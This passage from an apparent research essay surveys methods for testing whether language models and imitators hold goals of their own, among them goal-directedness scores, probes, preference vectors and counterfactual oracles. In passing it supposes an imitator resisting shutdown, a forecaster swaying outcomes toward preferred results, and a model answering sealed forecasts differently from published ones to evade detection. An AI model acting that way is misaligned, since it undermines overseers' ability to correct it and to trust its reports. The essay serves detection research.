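where the average is over the system's own choices. A system that chooses at random scores 0. One that always takes a uniquely best action scores log n.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best fit is β = log 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

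The calculation doesn't use a human baseline. In the three-action example, β = 1 fits the people's choices perfectly and gives a score of 0.27 nats. An exact imitator gets the same score. An imitator whose characters choose the safer of two options 98% of the time scores 0.60 for survival, out of a maximum of 0.69. The measure therefore registers a preference that the departure criterion misses.

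This test doesn't show whose preference it has found, and the score can depend on which variables the tester includes in the utility. Suppose that half of a predictor's letters come from landlords, who press for payment 90% of the time, and half from tenants, who do so 10% of the time. If the utility depends only on whether the rent gets paid, the predictor scores 0. If it depends on whether the writer gets what he wants, the predictor scores 0.37. The first utility tests for an unconditional preference, while the second also counts conditional ones. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness can be fully measured only if the utility can depend on the instruction.

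A tester who overlooks the right outcome may get a misleadingly low score. But scoring a system on its own outputs can make almost anything look purposeful, because any deterministic system is perfectly directed at producing the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on its text. The tester has to measure the text's effects, such as whether a customer buys. The tester also has to be able to try other behavior in the same environment, so a record of past conversations is not enough.

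One of their theorems makes distant goals easier to detect. If a system can affect next month only through tomorrow's events, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's events as toward next month's. A tester who measures everything through which the influence could pass therefore doesn't have to wait a month.

Success at an easy goal is weak evidence of purpose. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the scores of optimal agents fell because more behaviors now succeeded. An imitator would likewise score low for wanting something that nearly any behavior achieves.

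The measure is less useful for the bank forecaster, because any consistent choice looks like a purpose. If we treat his forecast as a choice between 0.1 and 0.9, always publishing 0.9 gets the maximum score of 0.69 for causing runs. A model that settled on 0.9 after an unlucky first batch gets the same score, and one that always publishes 0.1 gets 0.69 for preventing runs.

### Other goals that fit equally well

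A high score means that a goal predicts the behavior, but other goals may predict it too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior. They prove that any reward function fits any behavior if we choose the planner to suit it. In the three-action example, these three explanations all predict exactly the same choices:

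| Reward for best, middle and worst action | Planner |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Usually picks actions with a higher reward |
| −2, −1, 0 | Usually picks actions with a lower reward |
| 0, 0, 0 | Makes these choices whatever the reward is |

More observation doesn't help, because the explanations would all still fit even if we knew the agent's behavior in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, if we measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A reward and planner together determine the behavior, so a program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behavior. The third explanation needs a program barely longer than that, so it is among the simplest. The second only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann present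 parts of this argument as semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

The third explanation is close to porby's view of an imitator, which behaves as the salesman does without wanting anything. This explanation seems simpler, but it would be equally simple to conclude that the salesman himself wants nothing. We reject that conclusion because we already assume a good deal about how people's wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that we can't get them from observation alone. The dispute about imitators is partly about whether the same assumptions apply to a network.

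MacDermott and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity by assuming in advance that the planner is a noisy maximizer. Some remains because a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19 unless the tester added a sign to the measure.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a newer measure, by Everitt and colleagues, that is meant to separate goals from ability. It first estimates what a system can do, then how fully the system uses that ability for a task. Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2, a network that imitates human chess players, often encodes what it needs for a better move than the one it predicts. When Maia-2 imitates weak players, the measure might therefore show that it doesn't fully use its ability to win. At a high rating setting, the same network would seem to use its ability more fully, so the result would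 again depend on the player being imitated.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but a tester can often accept this limit. If an imitator resists being switched off, it may not matter much whether it wants to survive or just to finish the conversation.

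### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper explains that a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to stop the water, because the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right gets it 70% of the time. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn about the change. A mouse that wants cheese will switch sides, while one that only has a habit of going right will keep going right and get the cheese 30% of the time.

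This test detects accidental success, which the previous measure can't. The lookup table for the three actions fails it because its choices don't depend on what the actions are worth. A thermostat fails too, because if we rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have adapted, however, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adapt only if someone retrains them.

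A language model can adapt without retraining if it reads about the change. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes described in text. In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs.

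But the key still affected the model's moves. In the mazes without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, such an association can interfere with a model's pursuit of its assigned goal, and a tester could mistake it for a goal of the model's own.

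The test is weak when applied to an imitator of people, because people adapt and a good imitator adapts as well. If a company tells its salesmen that it now loses money on every sale, they will stop pushing the product, and an imitator that reads the same announcement should stop too. The test can distinguish an imitator that tracks goals from one that repeats old moves, but it can't determine whether the goal belongs to the imitator or to the people it imitates.

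A tester could change something that the character doesn't know about. Suppose a payment system charges a tenant whenever a letter contains the word "Tuesday". A note above the letter explains this to the model, but the landlord in the text hasn't seen it. A model with the purpose of getting the rent paid would have a reason to use the word more often, while a predictor of the landlord would not. This test works by provoking a departure from what the landlord would write, so it can't expose a purpose that never causes one. A model without that purpose might also use the word more often, because people who add such notes tend to write stories in which the trick works.

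### Forecasts that nobody reads

The outcomes in the bank forecaster's case no longer show what would have happened without his forecasts. A tester can recover some of this information by withholding a random share of the forecasts. Suppose the model forecasts a 0.9 probability of a run at each of 200 similar banks, and the newspaper publishes 100 of the forecasts, chosen at random, and seals the rest. If 10% of such banks ordinarily suffer runs, the sealed forecasts will be about 80 percentage points too high, and the departure will be visible again.

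Stuart Armstrong has proposed building this comparison into training. In his design, called a counterfactual oracle, the system's score depends only on answers that nobody reads. A forecast can't get a better score by influencing people, so the system has no incentive to influence them. The forecaster would then answer 0.1, the chance of a run if nobody read the forecast.

An error on the sealed banks shows that the forecasts have an influence, but not that the forecaster wants the result. Suppose that depositors at a bank panic at any published forecast, so only a forecast of 0.9 confirms itself. A forecaster who honestly predicts what will happen after publication has to say 0.9, and he will be just as wrong about the sealed cases as one who wants a run. The counterfactual oracle would say 0.1 and mislead every reader. To suspect a preference, the tester has to know that 0.1 would also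 have come true after publication. He could find out by publishing different forecasts for similar banks, but that could cause the runs he is worried about.

The comparison also works only if the model doesn't know which forecasts will stay sealed. If it knows, it can answer 0.1 for those and 0.9 for the rest, and both sets will be accurate. The tester would then have to compare the forecasts themselves instead of their errors. A gap between the two sets is suspicious only if the sealed forecast would also have been accurate if published.

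### Counting which outcomes come true

If a question has several self-confirming forecasts, a single answer reveals little about the forecaster, but a pattern over many questions might reveal more. Suppose a tester collects 20 unrelated questions, each with two self-confirming forecasts, one of which leads to an outcome that would benefit the model's developer. If the model were equally likely to choose either forecast, the chance of it choosing the beneficial one at least 16 times would be only about 0.6%.

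The questions have to be unrelated because one accident can determine many answers. An unlucky first batch of data might lead a model to forecast 0.9 for 100 similar banks, and those forecasts are better counted as one observation than as 100.

Even odds may also be the wrong expectation for models with no preference. In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads toward 0.1. If the starting forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 60% of models that favor neither outcome will end up at 0.1. The tester would need to estimate this share for each question and compare the model's choices with it.

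Other habits can look like a preference. A model might tend to give high numbers. If so, asking for the chance that a bank survives, instead of the chance of a run, should reverse the outcomes it picks. Marks and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they swapped heads and tails in their coin test. A forecaster who wants only a good score will pick the more predictable outcome, so the tester should choose questions where both outcomes are equally predictable.

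He should also decide in advance which kind of outcome to count. If he checks 100 possible goals, each with a 0.6% risk of a false alarm, he has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. This method may still be the most promising for self-confirming predictions, because it looks for a bias that can exist even when every forecast is accurate. But it would miss a forecaster who cares about only one question.

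### Finding maps and plans in the network

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between the world and a system's representation of it limit what we can infer about the system's goals from its behavior. A model that walks into a wall may not be aiming for the goal, or its representation of the world may not include the wall.

Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the maze from its internal values. They trained probes, small models that predict facts from those values. The probes identified the contents of about 70% of the squares and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probes reconstructed. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue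 the goal. Even so, the real maze predicted the model's moves better overall. About 87% of the moves were correct in the real maze, compared with 82.5% in the reconstructed one.

Another probe, used after the model had reasoned about the maze, predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A similar probe, used before the model had reasoned, predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the model seems to represent a rough plan as well as a map.

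But a probe can find information that the network isn't using at that point. When Arghal and colleagues replaced internal values with those from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place, the model's moves changed only if they replaced the values in all layers at once. Changing a single layer where the probes could read the map had no effect. As with look-ahead in chess networks, finding a map and a plan also doesn't show that the goal is the network's own.

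### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a preference in two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly showed each model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, including math problems, stories and harmful requests. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal values as it read that task alone.

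On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics that the researchers had left out of the probe's training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. The probe might have learned only what kinds of tasks the models tend to choose, so Gilg and colleagues also changed the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they told a model that it adored or hated cheese, its choices of cheese-related tasks shifted, and the probe's scores closely tracked those shifts. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether the character liked or disliked one subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma, the difference in the probe's scores between the two biographies was larger for the task matching that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

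The weights of the probe define a direction in the network's internal values, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. To test whether this vector affects choices, they added it to Gemma's internal values for the words of one task and subtracted it for the words of the other. Gemma then chose the first task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17%, in choices where Gemma had no firm preference.

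The result did not carry over to Qwen. The probe was slightly more accurate there, but steering had about a fifteenth of the effect in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that steering can control the choice.

A direction can control a model's choices even if the model doesn't need it to make them. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's internal values, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them. The choice probably depends on many directions at once. If so, a tester couldn't remove a preference by deleting the one direction he had found.

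These are tuned chat models, but the earlier report also tested the base version of Gemma, training a probe on its internal activations to predict the tuned version's choices. On topics left out of the probe's training, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the tuned version's activations and 0.35 for a simple representation of the text. The gap between the two versions was largest for topics that developers concentrate on in later training, such as harmful requests, math and coding.

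The report gives two readings of the 0.63. Prediction training may have taught the base model to represent what the current character values, and later training may have reused this for the Assistant. Or the base model may have only descriptive features that happen to correlate with the tuned model's preferences, much as an animal's representation that an action leads to food isn't itself a desire for food. Neither reading requires the base model to want anything. The base model also never made the choices the probe was predicting, so 0.63 doesn't measure its own preferences.

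### Traces of later training

A tester who has two versions of a model can look for what changed between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, averaged the differences between the two models' internal values at each of the first five tokens, and translated these averages into words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's internal values to see what it would write.

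One of their 33 test models was a cat-loving student from the subliminal learning experiments. The most prominent words in the difference between the student and the original model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the researchers ran the student on text unrelated to cats. The method therefore finds a trait that a tester would miss by comparing the student only with its training data.

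The researchers then gave this information to another language model and asked it to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only question the fine-tuned models, and it identified specific details over 30 times better.

These traces may be much fainter in ordinary models. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples, and found that mixing ordinary training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. The method also needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, and a base model that learned to imitate people's wish to survive has no earlier version that could write but lacked this wish. The traces also show a subject more clearly than a goal. Comparing a model that had learned false facts about baking with its earlier version also turned up many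 culinary words, but they aren't evidence that the model had a goal related to baking.

Similar caution applies to audits of models with hidden goals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites 2025 work by Bricken and colleagues, who built language model agents to look for problems that researchers had deliberately put into other models. The agents uncovered one model's hidden goal. This is encouraging because such tests have a known right answer, but a goal that researchers add through extra training may be easier to find than one that a model picks up by imitating millions of people.

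### Represented and held preferences

A system holds a preference, and doesn't merely represent it, if the preference guides the system's own choices instead of its predictions about someone else's. We can easily separate the two in a human expert on salesmen. If we convinced him that salesmen hate making sales, his predictions would change, but he might still run his own shop the same way. An imitator's prediction of what the salesman does next is also its own action, so the same test would not separate them.

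This makes the steering results hard to interpret. Steering with the preference vector can cause Gemma to choose a task, which would usually be good evidence of a preference. But changing a network's representation of what its character wants should also change what the character does, and therefore what the network writes.

Gilg and colleagues found some signs that the vector follows the character. By default, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. This order reversed when Gemma played a cruel character and the probe read the end of a prewritten answer. In Qwen, the difference shrank but did not reverse. Adding the vector in open-ended conversation made the cruel character crueler but did not increase cruelty in the ordinary Assistant.

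If one agent with fixed preferences were playing all of these characters, we might expect its preferences to appear in each of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a common element and found no clear evidence of one. When a probe trained on one character made errors about another, the errors tended toward the first character's preferences, with no special tendency toward the Assistant's. This is some evidence against such an agent, but only in one model and only for preferences that a linear probe can detect from choices between tasks.

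It is also uncertain how much the characters share. The abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* on the ICML website calls the representation "largely shared across personas", while the full paper claims only that some information transfers. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be sadistic, instead of telling it to play a character, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the new preferences, so a tester who relied on that probe could have missed them.

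Looking inside a forecaster raises a different difficulty, since believing that a bank run will happen and wanting one can both lead to a forecast of 0.9. A tester might distinguish the two by looking for an internal direction that changes published forecasts but not sealed ones. A belief about the bank's finances should affect both kinds of forecast, whereas a wish for a run gives the model a reason to change only the forecasts people will read. But beliefs about how depositors react to forecasts would also affect only the published ones, so the tester would have to hold those beliefs fixed. None of these studies tried this.

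Even comparing characters stops helping when nearly all of them share a preference, such as wanting to survive. A direction that favored staying alive in every character could be either the network's own preference or an accurate representation of what each character wants. To tell these apart, the tester would need characters who don't mind dying, and an exact imitator would play those correctly too.
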